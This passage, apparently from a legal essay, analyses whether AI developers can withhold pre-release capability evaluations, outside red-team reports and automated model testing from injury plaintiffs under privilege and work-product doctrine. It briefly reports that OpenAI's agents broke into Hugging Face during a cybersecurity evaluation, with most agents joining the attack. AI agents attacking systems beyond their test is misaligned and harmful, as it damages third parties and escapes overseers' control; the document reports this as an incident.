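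The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in this approach but left open whether to adopt it. It thought the two tests would produce different results only in close cases, such as when the legal purpose is just as significant as the other purpose. That may understate the difference. Read literally, the D.C. Circuit's test protects a communication whose legal purpose is significant but clearly secondary. A capability report could easily fit that description if a general counsel actually uses it but a release committee needs it more.

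In October 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's decision. According to NAAG, the law firm argued that the primary-purpose test makes judges weigh subjective motives after the fact, so lawyers and clients cannot know in advance what is safe to write down. The Court heard the case in 2023 and dismissed it without deciding it. Federal courts therefore still use different versions of the test.

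### California's dominant-purpose rule

State law governs privilege in most injury suits, and California's rule matters because so many AI developers are there. The rule focuses on why the client went to the lawyer. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court considered an opinion letter from a wage-law attorney whom Costco had hired to advise whether some of its warehouse managers were exempt from overtime rules. She interviewed two managers before writing it. When employees later sued for unpaid overtime, a court-appointed referee read the letter and concluded that its factual passages about the managers' jobs were not privileged, and the trial court ordered Costco to produce them.

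The California Supreme Court reversed the order. Costco had hired Hensley for legal advice, so the privilege covered the whole letter, including the facts in it. The employees could seek the same facts by other means, but not from the letter. The privilege would not have applied if Costco's dominant purpose in hiring her had been something else, such as getting business advice or having her negotiate on its behalf.

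Safety evaluations usually come from employees, not outside lawyers. California has a related rule for employee reports from a 1964 case, *D. I. Chadbourne v. Superior Court*. When an employer requires an employee to make a report that reaches the company's lawyer, the court asks what the employer's dominant purpose was in requiring it. Also, according to the opinions in *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court*, the dominant purpose of a particular communication will sometimes be critical. A developer therefore could not protect a routine report just by showing that it has a real attorney-client relationship with its general counsel.

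California's Evidence Code also bars a court from ordering a party to reveal a communication, even to the judge alone, to decide whether attorney-client privilege covers it. The judge can look at the surrounding facts, such as whether the lawyer was acting as a lawyer and whether the client meant the communication to be confidential. A California state judge could not have ordered OpenAI to submit its Slack messages for the kind of review Judge Wang gave them in New York.

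### Legal advice that the business later uses

An AI developer's lawyers would also rely on the Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp.* (2025). FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, allegedly channelled millions of dollars to the campaign funds of Larry Householder, a state politician who backed a law that promised the company a $1.3 billion bailout. In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Householder and subpoenaed the company, and its share price fell 45 percent the day after the complaint became public. Within a week, FirstEnergy and an independent committee of its board had each hired a law firm to investigate.

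Shareholders sued and asked for everything the two investigations produced. The trial court ordered FirstEnergy to hand it over, reasoning that the company had sought business advice, since it later used the findings to make business decisions. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, threw out the order in October 2025. It held that the privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice". Companies often ask lawyers about sales, pay plans and dismissals, and a company facing serious criminal and civil allegations will nearly always have business reasons for wanting legal advice too.

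The court separately held that the investigation files were work product, because FirstEnergy had prepared them in response to litigation it reasonably expected. The evidence was unusually strong. Within weeks, the company's directors and officers faced eight shareholder suits, and three state and federal regulators opened investigations. The shareholders' own side had told the trial court that there obviously would have been no internal investigation without the Justice Department's.

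The shareholders also argued that FirstEnergy had waived its protection by revealing some findings in an agreement with prosecutors and by sharing thousands of documents with its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments. Most of what the company disclosed had never been privileged, and stating only an investigation's conclusions does not reveal the lawyers' advice. Work-product protection is waived only by disclosure to an adversary, and on the evidence the auditor was not one. The National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Grants Extraordinary Relief in FirstEnergy Discovery Dispute* (2026) reports that the court has since declined to reconsider its decision.

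Law firms have drawn practical lessons from the ruling. Wachtell Lipton, which advises large companies, recommends documenting clearly that the purpose of an investigation is to obtain legal advice. Heller, Ongun and colleagues warn in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* that an investigation must anticipate litigation or regulatory action to stay privileged. That requirement is too strict for attorney-client privilege. The California court in *Costco* held that it did not matter whether Hensley's letter anticipated litigation, and the Ninth Circuit treats the privilege as covering any legal matter.

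*FirstEnergy* protects legal advice that a company goes on to use in its business, but an ordinary capability evaluation contains no legal advice. The developer could argue that its release committee, like FirstEnergy's management, was only putting legal advice to a business use. But FirstEnergy's lawyers gathered the facts, analysed them and advised the directors, who then acted. In an ordinary evaluation, scientists gather the facts and send them to executives, who decide whether to release the model. The test is done to inform that decision, and no lawyer needs to be involved.

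### Merck and the argument from regulation

Drug companies are a closer comparison than utilities or defence contractors, because their scientists test products for hazards before and after release. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when trial data showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of people sued. According to *In re Vioxx* (E.D. La. 2007), Merck produced more than two million documents in the federal litigation but withheld about 30,000 as privileged, mostly internal emails and attachments.

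Judge Eldon Fallon first read all 81 boxes of disputed documents himself. After an appeals court suggested a different procedure, he appointed Paul Rice, a law professor and leading authority on the privilege, to examine a sample of 2,000 documents and another 600 that the plaintiffs chose. Rice applied the primary-purpose test. In his order, Fallon reproduced Rice's reasoning as a framework for the individual rulings, then addressed Merck's objections. Urda (2007), in *Merck Told To Fork Over Disputed Documents*, reported that Fallon ordered the company to begin handing over documents.

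Merck argued that the government regulates the drug industry so thoroughly that almost everything a drug company does raises a legal problem. Rice agreed that regulation mattered, and he came to accept that a lawyer's edits to a television advertisement could be legal advice. But he concluded in *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* that Merck still had to prove the legal purpose of each document. Otherwise the privilege would shield most of the industry's internal communications, including evidence of what a company knew and whether it warned people in time. An AI developer facing new safety laws could make nearly the same argument, and I expect it would fail for the same reason.

 

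Merck also argued that emails sent to several departments at once were privileged because everyone who commented was helping the lawyers reach a legally sound draft. Rice replied that every company works this way, and that one could as easily call the lawyers' contribution scientific. He generally treated documents sent to lawyers and non-lawyers together for review as unprivileged, though Merck could black out the lawyers' comments if they were legal advice. He treated lawyers' comments on science or marketing like anyone else's unless Merck showed that they were mainly legal.

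Merck's lawyers reviewed documents under a company manual that reflected federal regulations, and Merck treated this work as legal advice. Rice answered that the privilege covers advice about the law, not about "the rules that we impose on ourselves". By that reasoning, an AI developer's lawyer who tells the safety team whether a score crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework is not giving legal advice. Her answer might qualify if a statute required the developer to follow its framework, because what the threshold means would then be partly a legal question.

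Merck's legal department could also block a publication until the authors met its concerns. Rice thought this made the lawyers decision-makers, and that a company cannot hand its decisions to lawyers and then keep them secret. A developer that gave its general counsel a vote on the release committee, or a veto, would face the same objection. Following a lawyer's advice does not make the resulting decision privileged either. One claim failed for this reason in the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Court's Rulings on Merck's Objections to the Special Master's Recommendations* (2007).

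Merck won some of these disputes. Rice upheld claims over memos that went only to a lawyer, even when company policy required employees to send them. After the Food and Drug Administration sent Merck warning letters, he treated its work on the replies much like preparing court papers. He also changed many of his initial rulings once Merck explained its lawyers' work on each document. *Vioxx* is a trial-court ruling, older than *Kellogg*, and a court using the Washington test might protect more. But the documents on which Merck lost its claims most closely resemble an AI developer's routine safety records.

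### What developers use evaluations for

To apply any of these tests, a judge needs evidence of why the company ran the evaluation. AI developers publish a good deal of this evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards and release both depend on the results. The company's more recent account describes a safety review before each new stage of development, so the results can affect training too.

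OpenAI's decisions in 2026 followed that pattern. A plaintiffs' lawyer could cite the August announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities and the GPT-5.6 system card to a judge as evidence that OpenAI tests models to decide how to handle them.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, 200 or more employees get each full Risk Report. They presumably don't all need legal advice to do their jobs, so the wide circulation is also evidence of a business purpose.

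If a developer claimed that an evaluation was for legal advice, but its own published framework listed the same evaluation as a condition of release, the claim would be hard to believe without detailed evidence from the people involved. A court would still have to look at the particular test, because the framework may describe only the main testing programme and lawyers may ask for other tests for their own reasons.

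### Would the developer have run the test without a lawyer?

Suppose the general counsel had been on leave for the whole month before the release. The evaluation would have been the same, except that the general counsel would not have read it. The safety team would still have written the protocol, run the biology prompts, hired the contractor and reported to the committee, because the framework required the test and the executives needed the answer.

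If a developer needed the evaluation for its release decision, that would be strong evidence against its privilege claim in a court that applies the primary-purpose test. The Ninth Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's explanation that the privilege protects disclosures that clients might not have made without it. A developer that has to know whether its model can help make a weapon would test for that even without the privilege.

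The fact that an evaluation was required anyway would count for less in the D.C. Circuit. Federal regulations required KBR to investigate whether or not it wanted legal advice, and Kavanaugh rejected the trial judge's rule that this defeated the privilege. But KBR's lawyers ran the inquiry. In the hypothetical evaluation, regulations or company policy would require the test and no lawyer would be involved, so obtaining legal advice would not be one of its significant purposes.

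The kind of question also matters. KBR, FirstEnergy and Upjohn each had reason to suspect that somebody had broken the law, and needed lawyers to find out what had happened, whether it was illegal and what the consequences might be. Developers run capability evaluations to find out what a model can do and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Those questions are scientific and commercial unless somebody also asks a legal one.

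Timing alone does not settle the question. Costco asked about its current treatment of managers rather than a past scandal, and the court still protected the advice. In the Workday litigation, the judge accepted that lawyers had arranged the company's bias tests for legal advice rather than for the business. But bias tests are unusually closely connected to the law, because a difference in how a tool treats older and younger applicants can itself be evidence of unlawful discrimination. A model's score on questions about growing a pathogen usually has no such direct legal meaning.

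An evaluation after an incident would have a much better claim to privilege. Suppose people fall ill, and the developer's general counsel asks two researchers to rerun the old prompts on the released model so she can work out whether the safeguards failed and what the company might owe. Their report would resemble the answers that Upjohn's managers gave to its lawyers. The developer could probably withhold it, unless the safety team had asked for the same rerun to repair the product. Either way, the privilege would not cover the tests from the year before.

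### The capability report under each test

The outcome depends partly on how the report came about. The table gives the likely result for three versions of the hypothetical.

| How the report came about | The primary purpose | One of the significant purposes | California's dominant purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team writes it for the release committee, and no lawyer asks for it. | Produce | Produce | Produce |
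| The safety team sends it to the committee and the general counsel at the same time. | Produce, with her legal comments blacked out | Probably produce | Probably produce |
| The general counsel orders it so that she can give legal advice, and the committee also relies on it. | Probably produce | Possibly withhold | Unclear |

In the original hypothetical, no lawyer asked for the report, and this is also the version closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic describe. The report fails every test because nobody wrote it to get legal advice. It would not become privileged if the general counsel later read it while writing her liability memo.

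Sending the report to the lawyer and the committee at the same time does very little to make it privileged. Rice's approach in *Vioxx* would treat it as a document for general review. The Washington test is looser, but copying in a lawyer is weak evidence that legal advice was a significant purpose. The developer could withhold a covering email in which the safety lead asks the lawyer whether the results create a duty to warn customers. It might also be able to withhold the lawyer's copy of the report, since Rice and the California courts protect some documents that a client sends to a lawyer for advice, but the plaintiffs would still get the committee's copy.

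It is uncertain whether attorney-client privilege covers a report that the general counsel orders herself. She might tell the safety team which legal questions she needs to answer, receive the draft first and use it in written advice. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a judge would still ask whether the company wanted the report mainly for her advice or for the release decision. If the release committee could not have met without the report, release would look like the main purpose. In the D.C. Circuit, the developer would have a respectable argument that privilege applies because her advice was one significant purpose of the report, even if the release decision was another. That argument is stronger for the report she received than for the committee's copy, particularly if that copy contained no legal advice.

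A California court could rule either way, and the result would be more absolute. If the developer's dominant purpose in requiring the report was to inform its lawyer, the plaintiffs would get none of it, and the judge could not order the company to reveal the scores to check the privilege claim. If the dominant purpose was the release decision, the report would be an ordinary business record.

The test that helps developers most is also unlikely to apply in the hypothetical suit, because the Washington court's rule governs federal claims in its own courts and the injured people would probably sue under state law. The rule could matter if a federal agency sued a developer in Washington under a federal statute. In a California injury suit, the plaintiffs could not ask the judge to read the report before ruling on the privilege, so they would have to rely on the published framework, the committee's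 records and the researchers' testimony about who asked them to write the report.

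## Can outside testers be brought under a lawyer's privilege?

The hypothetical developer also wants to withhold the report written by its outside contractor, the firm of biologists who spent two weeks trying to get dangerous help out of the model. The contractor poses a problem that the developer's own staff don't, because a company normally loses privilege over anything it shares with an outsider. US courts make an exception for outsiders who help a lawyer understand her client, and many make another for contractors who work much as employees do.

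### The accountant as interpreter

Judges trace the exception for a lawyer's helpers to Judge Friendly's opinion in *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills, worked for a tax law firm in New York. A grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, asked Kovel why Hopps had sent him a statement of his assets and liabilities. Kovel refused to answer. His side argued that everything a client told a law firm's employee was privileged, while the government argued that nothing a client told an accountant ever could be. The trial judge agreed with the government and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt.

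Friendly, writing for the federal appeals court that covers New York, thought both sides were wrong. He compared Kovel to an interpreter. If a client speaks only a foreign language, the privilege survives when the lawyer brings in an interpreter. Friendly thought it should also survive when the lawyer sends the client to an interpreter who interviews him alone and then summarizes the conversation for the lawyer, perhaps drawing on the interpreter's own knowledge. An accountant can do the same with a complicated tax story, because accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers.

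The comparison holds only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice. There is no privilege if the client wants only accounting work or the accountant's own advice, and lawyers can't create one simply by putting "accountants, scientists or investigators" on their payrolls. A client who talks to his own accountant first has no privilege in that conversation, even if he later takes the same problem to a lawyer. Friendly admitted that this line might look arbitrary. The court sent the case back to the trial judge because nobody had established why Hopps was dealing with Kovel and not with one of the lawyers.

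Lawyers now call this kind of engagement a Kovel arrangement, and part of it suits AI testing well, because few lawyers could tell from a transcript whether a model has given a dangerous answer. A biologist who reads the transcript for the general counsel and explains that the model corrected a mistake that usually stops beginners is acting as an interpreter. But if the safety team had hired her and discussed the results with her before any lawyer was involved, those conversations would not be privileged.

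### When the expert finds out something new

A red-teaming contractor usually finds out something the client does not know, and courts have been much less willing to protect such findings than an interpreter's account of what the client already knows.

In 1989 the investment bank Goldman Sachs pitched Paramount a deal meant to reduce its taxes. Paramount's tax counsel, Eugene Meyers, met one of the bankers, David Ackert, several times to learn how the deal worked so he could advise the company. Seven years later the IRS wanted to question Ackert, and Paramount claimed privilege over the conversations. In *United States of America v. David A. Ackert* (1999), Judge Leval assumed that the talks had significantly helped Meyers give legal advice, but still ruled for the IRS. A conversation with an outsider doesn't become privileged just because it is important to the lawyer's work. Meyers had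 gone to Ackert for information that Paramount didn't have, so Ackert was not interpreting Paramount's information for him.

A developer might reply that it owns the model, so a contractor who tests it only draws out information the client already holds. *United States Postal Service v. Phelps Dodge Refining Corp* (1994), decided by Magistrate Judge Go in New York, suggests that this argument would fail. The dispute concerned contaminated land that the defendants had sold to the Postal Service in December 1986. In 1985, while they still owned the land, they hired an engineering firm to study the soil and oversee the clean-up, and in 1989 they hired another firm to plan further work. Their in-house lawyers were closely involved and often dealt with the consultants directly.

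Go held that none of the documents exchanged between the consultants and the company or its lawyers was privileged. The consultants had collected information that the lawyers could not get from the company, rather than putting the company's own information into a form the lawyers could use. She refused to protect the data or the opinions and recommendations that the consultants based on it. She could imagine "few, if any" circumstances in which a scientist or engineer who gathers data would count as a lawyer's agent.

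Owning the land did not mean the company knew what was in the soil. Similarly, a developer has all of its model's weights but doesn't know what an expert attacker can get out of the model until someone tries.

Go's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its language is sweeping. She had to distinguish her case from *FTC v. TRW*, a 1980 decision closer to software testing, in which a credit-reporting company had commissioned a consultant's study of its complex computer system. The federal appeals court in Washington thought privilege might apply to such a study but rejected the claim because the company had not supplied enough facts. Go pointed out that the study was arguably meant to help lawyers in litigation, while the soil work clearly served other purposes.

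Some courts have extended privilege to experts much like those denied it in these cases. The Connecticut Law Tribune's *Attorney Client Privilege Covers Consultants* (2000) describes a unanimous ruling by the Connecticut Supreme Court that an environmental consultant's report was privileged. The company's outside lawyers had hired the consultant to help answer a state regulator's inquiry, so the report served a legal purpose from the start. McGuireWoods notes a case in which the privilege covered an investment bank that was helping a company buy patents. The court stressed an earlier decision, *Cavallaro v. United States* (2002), which requires the outsider's help to be nearly indispensable or to serve some specialised purpose in the communication between lawyer and client.

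Hiring the testers through a lawyer is not enough, though. According to the MGKF Litigation Blog, a federal court in Indiana refused in 2017 to protect communications between a company's lawyers and the environmental consultants they had hired, largely because the consultants also did other work. In the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Adlman* (1998), a dissenting judge recalled that the company had lost its privilege claim only because it kept no record distinguishing the consultation at issue with its accounting firm from its ordinary business with that firm. A developer would face the same objection if its lawyers hired a red-teaming firm for one job when that firm already tested every model the developer built.

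### A required report and the file behind it

In *USA v. Mark Richey, et al* (2011), Judge Smith considered the case of an expert whom a law firm had hired from the beginning. Alan and Wendy Pesky wanted a tax deduction for a conservation easement (a legal restriction on developing land) that their partnership had granted to a charity. Their lawyers hired Mark Richey, an appraiser, to value it. Tax regulations required the Peskys to file an appraisal with their return, and they attached Richey's, which noted that further data, reasoning and analysis remained in his file. When the IRS demanded the file, the Peskys and Richey claimed that all of it was privileged, and the trial judge agreed.

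The Ninth Circuit reversed. Smith reasoned that Richey's communications about preparing the appraisal were made to find out what the easement was worth, not to give legal advice. Documents in the file that were not communications were not privileged. The Peskys had also failed to identify any particular communication that deserved protection. The court did not rule out that one existed and sent the case back so the trial judge could read the file.

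The arrangement resembles a system card, in which the developer publishes a few paragraphs about a contractor's work and keeps the full report and transcripts private. If OpenAI ordered an outside assessment under its framework, its purpose would be to settle doubts about a model and decide what to do, so under *Richey* having a law firm sign the contract would make little difference.

The Peskys needed the appraisal to claim their deduction. A developer whose framework permits an outside assessment but doesn't require one has a little more room to argue that it sought the assessment for legal advice, but it would need evidence from the lawyer who requested it.

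### Contractors who work like employees

A developer could instead argue that the tester should be treated as part of the client. *Upjohn* protects what employees tell a company's lawyers, and some contractors do an employee's job.

The leading case is the Eighth Circuit's *In Re Bieter Company* (1994). Bieter was a partnership that existed to develop one piece of farmland in Minnesota. It hired Dennis Klohs as an independent contractor to find tenants, under an agreement that he was not its agent, employee or partner. But he worked from Bieter's office, dealt with its managing partner every day, represented it before the city council and met its lawyers, sometimes alone. Judge Heaney concluded that Klohs was "the functional equivalent of an employee", and that it would undermine the purpose of the privilege if lawyers could not talk confidentially to the person who knew most about the project.

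Not everything a contractor writes is privileged, even when the contractor is treated as an employee. Heaney still required Klohs's communications to meet conditions much like those in *Upjohn*, such as being made at a superior's direction to get legal advice.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the doctrine in *United States v. Graf* (2010). James Graf had helped found a fraudulent health insurer but had no official title, because California had barred him from the insurance business. After a court-appointed fiduciary took over the company and waived its privilege, Graf tried to stop its lawyers from testifying for the prosecution by arguing that he had been an outside consultant. Judge Tallman held that he was a functional employee who managed staff and spoke for the company to its lawyers. The privilege therefore belonged to the company, which could waive it without his consent. An AI developer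 could likewise waive its privilege without the consent of a contract red-teamer who qualified as a functional employee.

McGuireWoods reports that a growing number of courts treat such contractors as employees, but it is hard to predict who will qualify. *Graf* gave lower courts no list of factors (Presnell on Privileges, *Court Identifies Functional-Employee “Dispositive Question,” Then Rejects Privilege for Company’s Advisor*, 2020). A district court in the same circuit later denied that status to a consultant who had spent hundreds of hours learning a company's business.

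A freelance security researcher who has worked alongside a developer's safety team for a year, testing each model and answering to the head of safety, would have a reasonable claim to be treated like an employee for privilege purposes. If she asked the in-house lawyer whether a finding had to be reported to a regulator, the developer could probably withhold the message. Her test reports would be no better protected than those of the team's employees.

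### Four kinds of outside tester

Suppose the developer's outside law firm had hired the biologists. Eichen and colleagues recommend this, with a lawyer directing the work and an engagement letter stating its legal purpose, because courts have protected outsiders who translate technical matters for lawyers. The letter would be useful evidence, but judges also look at what the expert did. If the law firm gave the biologists the safety team's existing transcripts and asked which answers would really help someone make a weapon, they would be interpreting existing material. If it gave them the model and asked them to get past its safeguards, they would be producing new findings, and *Ackert* and *Phelps Dodge* would both count against the privilege claim. The claim would be weaker still if the biologists sent their findings to engineers so they could fix the problems.

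In *United States v. Kovel*, Judge Friendly reasoned that privilege could cover an interpreter who questions the client alone and gives the lawyer his own summary. A developer could argue that privilege might likewise cover a red-teamer who questions the model alone and reports to the lawyer. But the model is not the client, and no one at the company is confiding in a lawyer through it.

A biological uplift study is even harder to describe as translation. Typically, an expert gives one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary resources, sets both a task that matters for making a weapon, and compares the results. The data come from the volunteers' performance, which nobody at the developer knew beforehand. The study would also answer a question that OpenAI already asks when rating models under its own framework. If the general counsel later asked the expert to explain what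 the difference between the groups might mean for the company's liability, that conversation could well be privileged, but the study itself would not be.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test developers' models and publish much of what they find, and the developer can't claim that published findings are confidential. Unpublished material would also be difficult to protect, because an evaluator valued for its independence is hard to present as a lawyer's agent. Go ordered the production of most drafts of documents meant for outsiders, even though many carried in-house lawyers' handwritten comments. She said that a draft might be privileged if a lawyer had helped prepare it for the purpose of legal advice, or if it contained information that the client had decided to leave out. Unless one of those exceptions applied, a plaintiff could expect to see an evaluator's draft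 with the developer's requested changes. A confidentiality agreement would stop the evaluator from publishing the draft voluntarily, but it wouldn't make the draft privileged.

Government institutes have even less connection to the developer's lawyer. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models for their governments, and neither takes instructions from a developer's counsel. If an institute sends the developer its results, the developer's copy is an ordinary record in its files. The US government might have its own grounds for withholding some of the US center's internal papers. In *Phelps Dodge* the Postal Service claimed a separate privilege for officials' opinions and recommendations before a decision, but that privilege belongs to the government, and a developer could not invoke it. Whether a developer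 loses protection for its own privileged tests by showing them to an institute is a question of waiver.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have recently given independent evaluators more access, which makes privilege harder to claim over what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published the following month, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Redwood Research, another outside group, published reports on the same day. A developer's claim to privilege would normally be strongest for an investigation after an incident, yet much of this one is public. OpenAI's lawyers could still have run a separate, confidential inquiry.

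In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

A court is unlikely to treat an embedded evaluator as the developer's functional employee if she answers to an outside organisation. She might resemble Klohs in being in the building every day and knowing the product well, but Klohs spoke for Bieter, while she would be there to check on the developer. The developer's lawyers would then have to be careful about which meetings she attends and which channels she can read, because sharing their advice with her could waive the company's privilege.

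### Tests that models run

Many of the testers are now AI models. A developer can have one model write thousands of hostile prompts and another grade the answers, with little human involvement.

The only judicial remark that bears on whether an AI model can be a lawyer's helper is in Judge Rakoff's memorandum in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), which rejected a criminal defendant's claim of privilege over his exchanges with Claude. Heppner knew that he was the target of a fraud investigation, and he used Claude to draft reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Rakoff, referring to *Kovel*, wrote that if they had, Claude "might arguably be said" to have worked like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. The remark was not necessary to his decision. Inside Privacy, a blog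 from the law firm Covington, describes the holdings as confined to the case's specific facts, in which the defendant used a public tool without direction from a lawyer.

A developer's lawyer could use the remark. If she told a model to read 50,000 test transcripts and summarise the ones that raise legal questions, the summary would be close to what an interpreter provides. She would also avoid one of Heppner's problems if the developer ran its own model on its own computers, because it would share nothing with an outsider. Rakoff found that Heppner's conversations were not confidential because he had used a public service whose privacy policy allowed Anthropic to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others.

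The remark would give less support to a privilege claim over automated red-teaming. A model that attacks another model and records what happens is gathering data, as the engineers did when they sampled the soil. If a human scientist doing that work would not count as the lawyer's agent, it is hard to see why software would. The developer would do better to rely on the Workday ruling and argue that its lawyers were involved closely enough in designing the test that the prompts and results would reveal their thinking.

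### The biologists' report

In the hypothetical, the safety team hired the biologists as part of its ordinary testing, so the plaintiffs should get their report. The developer wanted the biologists' opinion of the model, not a lawyer's. The biologists supplied facts the developer didn't have, and two weeks of work is far too little to make them functional employees. Sending the report to the general counsel afterwards would not make it privileged. As Rakoff put it, unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client shares them with a lawyer.

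If outside counsel had hired the biologists, the answer would be less certain, partly because state law would probably govern the suit. Friendly noted that a 1951 California Supreme Court decision broadly agreed with his analysis, so a California judge might begin with a similar one. A court that followed Connecticut's example could protect a report written to help lawyers answer a regulator. A court still seems more likely to order disclosure of a report that mainly records new answers from the model, although the developer might be able to black out passages that respond to the lawyers' legal questions.

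The plaintiffs' lawyers can also subpoena the biologists directly, just as the grand jury subpoenaed Kovel and the IRS summoned Ackert and Richey. The biologists will have their own notes, drafts and memories. The developer could object to particular questions about what its lawyers had told the biologists, but in the original version of the test the biologists never dealt with a lawyer.

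## Are evaluations prepared in anticipation of litigation?

Work-product protection might cover the biologists' report even though attorney-client privilege does not, because it extends to documents prepared by a party's consultants and does not depend on a lawyer's advice. The developer would have to show that the biologists prepared the report in anticipation of litigation. In *In re Grand Jury*, the Ninth Circuit described the test for anticipation as broader than the primary-purpose test, since it depends only on what caused a document to be created. Even this broader test does little to protect a routine safety evaluation, because the cause is usually a planned release.

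### Hickman v. Taylor

The U.S. Supreme Court established work-product protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), a case about a tug that sank, drowning some of its crew. The owners' lawyer interviewed survivors and took written statements. The representative of one of the dead men sued and asked for copies of the written statements and an exact account of the oral ones. The survivors had already testified at a public hearing, and he gave no reason for needing the lawyer's versions. The trial court held the defendants in contempt for refusing, but an appeals court reversed that ruling and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal.

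The U.S. Supreme Court worried that if opponents could read a lawyer's files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". A plaintiff with a good enough reason might still get written statements, for instance if a witness could no longer be found. But the Court thought that no showing of necessity in that case could justify making the lawyer reveal what witnesses had told him aloud, since his account would include his own impressions.

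Rule 26(b)(3) keeps the distinction between what courts call fact work product and opinion work product. An opponent can get fact work product, such as photographs or measurements taken for a lawsuit, by showing substantial need. Opinion work product shows how a lawyer or other representative sees the case, and courts disagree about whether an opponent can ever get it. In *United States v. Adlman* (1998), the Second Circuit left that question open but required at least a "highly persuasive showing". The Ninth Circuit allows disclosure if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue and the need is compelling.

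If the developer's lawyers ask the safety team to rerun the biology prompts to prepare for trial, the new scores would be fact work product. A note on which answers would look worst to a jury would be opinion work product.

### Would the document exist anyway?

*Adlman* concerned Sequa, an aerospace manufacturer that planned in 1989 to combine two subsidiaries, a move that would produce a very large tax loss. Monroe Adlman, its vice president for taxes, asked a lawyer and accountant at Arthur Andersen how the IRS might challenge the plan, and received a 58-page memorandum on the likely challenges, the legal theories Sequa could use and the probable result in court. Sequa combined the subsidiaries and claimed a $35 million refund, then refused to give the IRS the memorandum.

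The trial judge ruled against Sequa partly because the memorandum's main purpose was to help the company decide whether to do the deal. On appeal, Judge Leval thought this might have been the wrong test. He held that a business purpose does not disqualify a document prepared because of expected litigation. In one of his examples, a competitor threatens to sue a publisher over the rights to a book, and the publisher's lawyers assess its chances in court so that it can decide whether to publish. If the competitor did sue, Leval saw no reason why it should get to read the assessment.

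He also wrote that the "because of" test does not protect a document that the company would have created "in essentially similar form irrespective of the litigation". He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Sequa would have ordered substantially the same memorandum if it had not expected litigation with the IRS.

The drafting committee's 1970 note on the federal rule had already set much the same limit, excluding from protection materials assembled "in the ordinary course of business, or pursuant to public requirements unrelated to litigation".

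An ordinary pre-release evaluation fits that exclusion closely. If Congress gave AI developers complete immunity from lawsuits, OpenAI would still need test scores to choose safeguards under its framework, and Anthropic's experts would still draft Risk Reports for the chief executive and the board. The reports might differ in a few sentences but would be essentially the same. If a statute also requires the evaluation, the committee's remark about public requirements counts against the developer too.

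The broader test can therefore give a developer less protection than the narrower one. If the general counsel orders the capability report to help her give legal advice, and the release committee also relies on it, the developer's work-product claim in the D.C. Circuit would be weaker than its privilege claim. The committee would have needed a similar report even if nobody expected a lawsuit.

The developer might answer that the prospect of litigation changed the report. For example, the general counsel might have asked for an extra chapter on which misuse a jury would consider foreseeable. That chapter could qualify for work-product protection, because the committee would not have wanted it without the prospect of litigation. The Second Circuit allows a judge to treat parts of a document differently, so the plaintiffs might receive the report without that chapter.

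### Expecting to be sued by somebody

AI developers expect lawsuits, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already defending several. *Adlman* helps them a little, since under its reasoning a claim would not fail merely because the developer had not yet released the model. The majority found no support in the work-product rule for Judge Kearse's argument, in dissent, that a company cannot anticipate litigation that will arise only if it goes ahead with a deal it is still considering.

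But Sequa expected a specific dispute with the IRS. The agency had examined the company's tax returns every year for at least 30 years, the refund was large enough that federal law required a report to a congressional committee, and no case or IRS ruling directly addressed Sequa's tax position. Before release, the developer in the hypothetical does not know who might sue, over what injury or when.

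Courts differ on how definite the threat of litigation must be. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, has required an actual claim, or a potential claim following an event that could reasonably lead to litigation. A developer could argue that discovering a dangerous capability is such an event. That argument might succeed, but it is weakened because at that point nobody has been hurt and the company can still decide not to release the model.

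For routine tests, the choice of standard would rarely matter. Leval quoted a leading treatise's rule that documents prepared in the regular course of business have no protection "even though litigation is already in prospect". A developer could therefore have to produce routine test results even if it was certain that it would be sued. Otherwise, any manufacturer of a dangerous product could withhold its safety testing because dangerous products lead to lawsuits.

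The expectation of litigation matters more for a test that the company would not otherwise run. Suppose that before release, a state attorney general threatens to sue the developer unless it adds a particular safeguard. The developer's lawyers have the safety team test the model with and without the safeguard to help them prepare a response. Those results might well be work product, unless the release committee had already planned the same comparison.

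### Tests run after an incident

The developer's argument is much easier to make once something has gone wrong. In May 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency told Ponderosa, a paint manufacturer, that it was under investigation for violating waste laws. Ponderosa hired a lawyer, John McCreedy, who hired an environmental consultant, Mark Torf. Torf interviewed witnesses, inspected properties, and sampled and tested paint. His work helped McCreedy prepare a defence, but it also helped the company answer the EPA's request for information and carry out a clean-up agreed with the agency. Almost two years later, a grand jury subpoenaed his records.

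The Ninth Circuit adopted the "because of" test in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2004), usually called *Torf*. The government argued that Torf would have produced much the same documents anyway to meet the EPA's demands. The court rejected this argument after looking at all the circumstances, concluding that the litigation purpose was part of everything Torf did and could not be separated from the clean-up. Ponderosa had cooperated with the EPA to avoid litigation over the same suspected violations.

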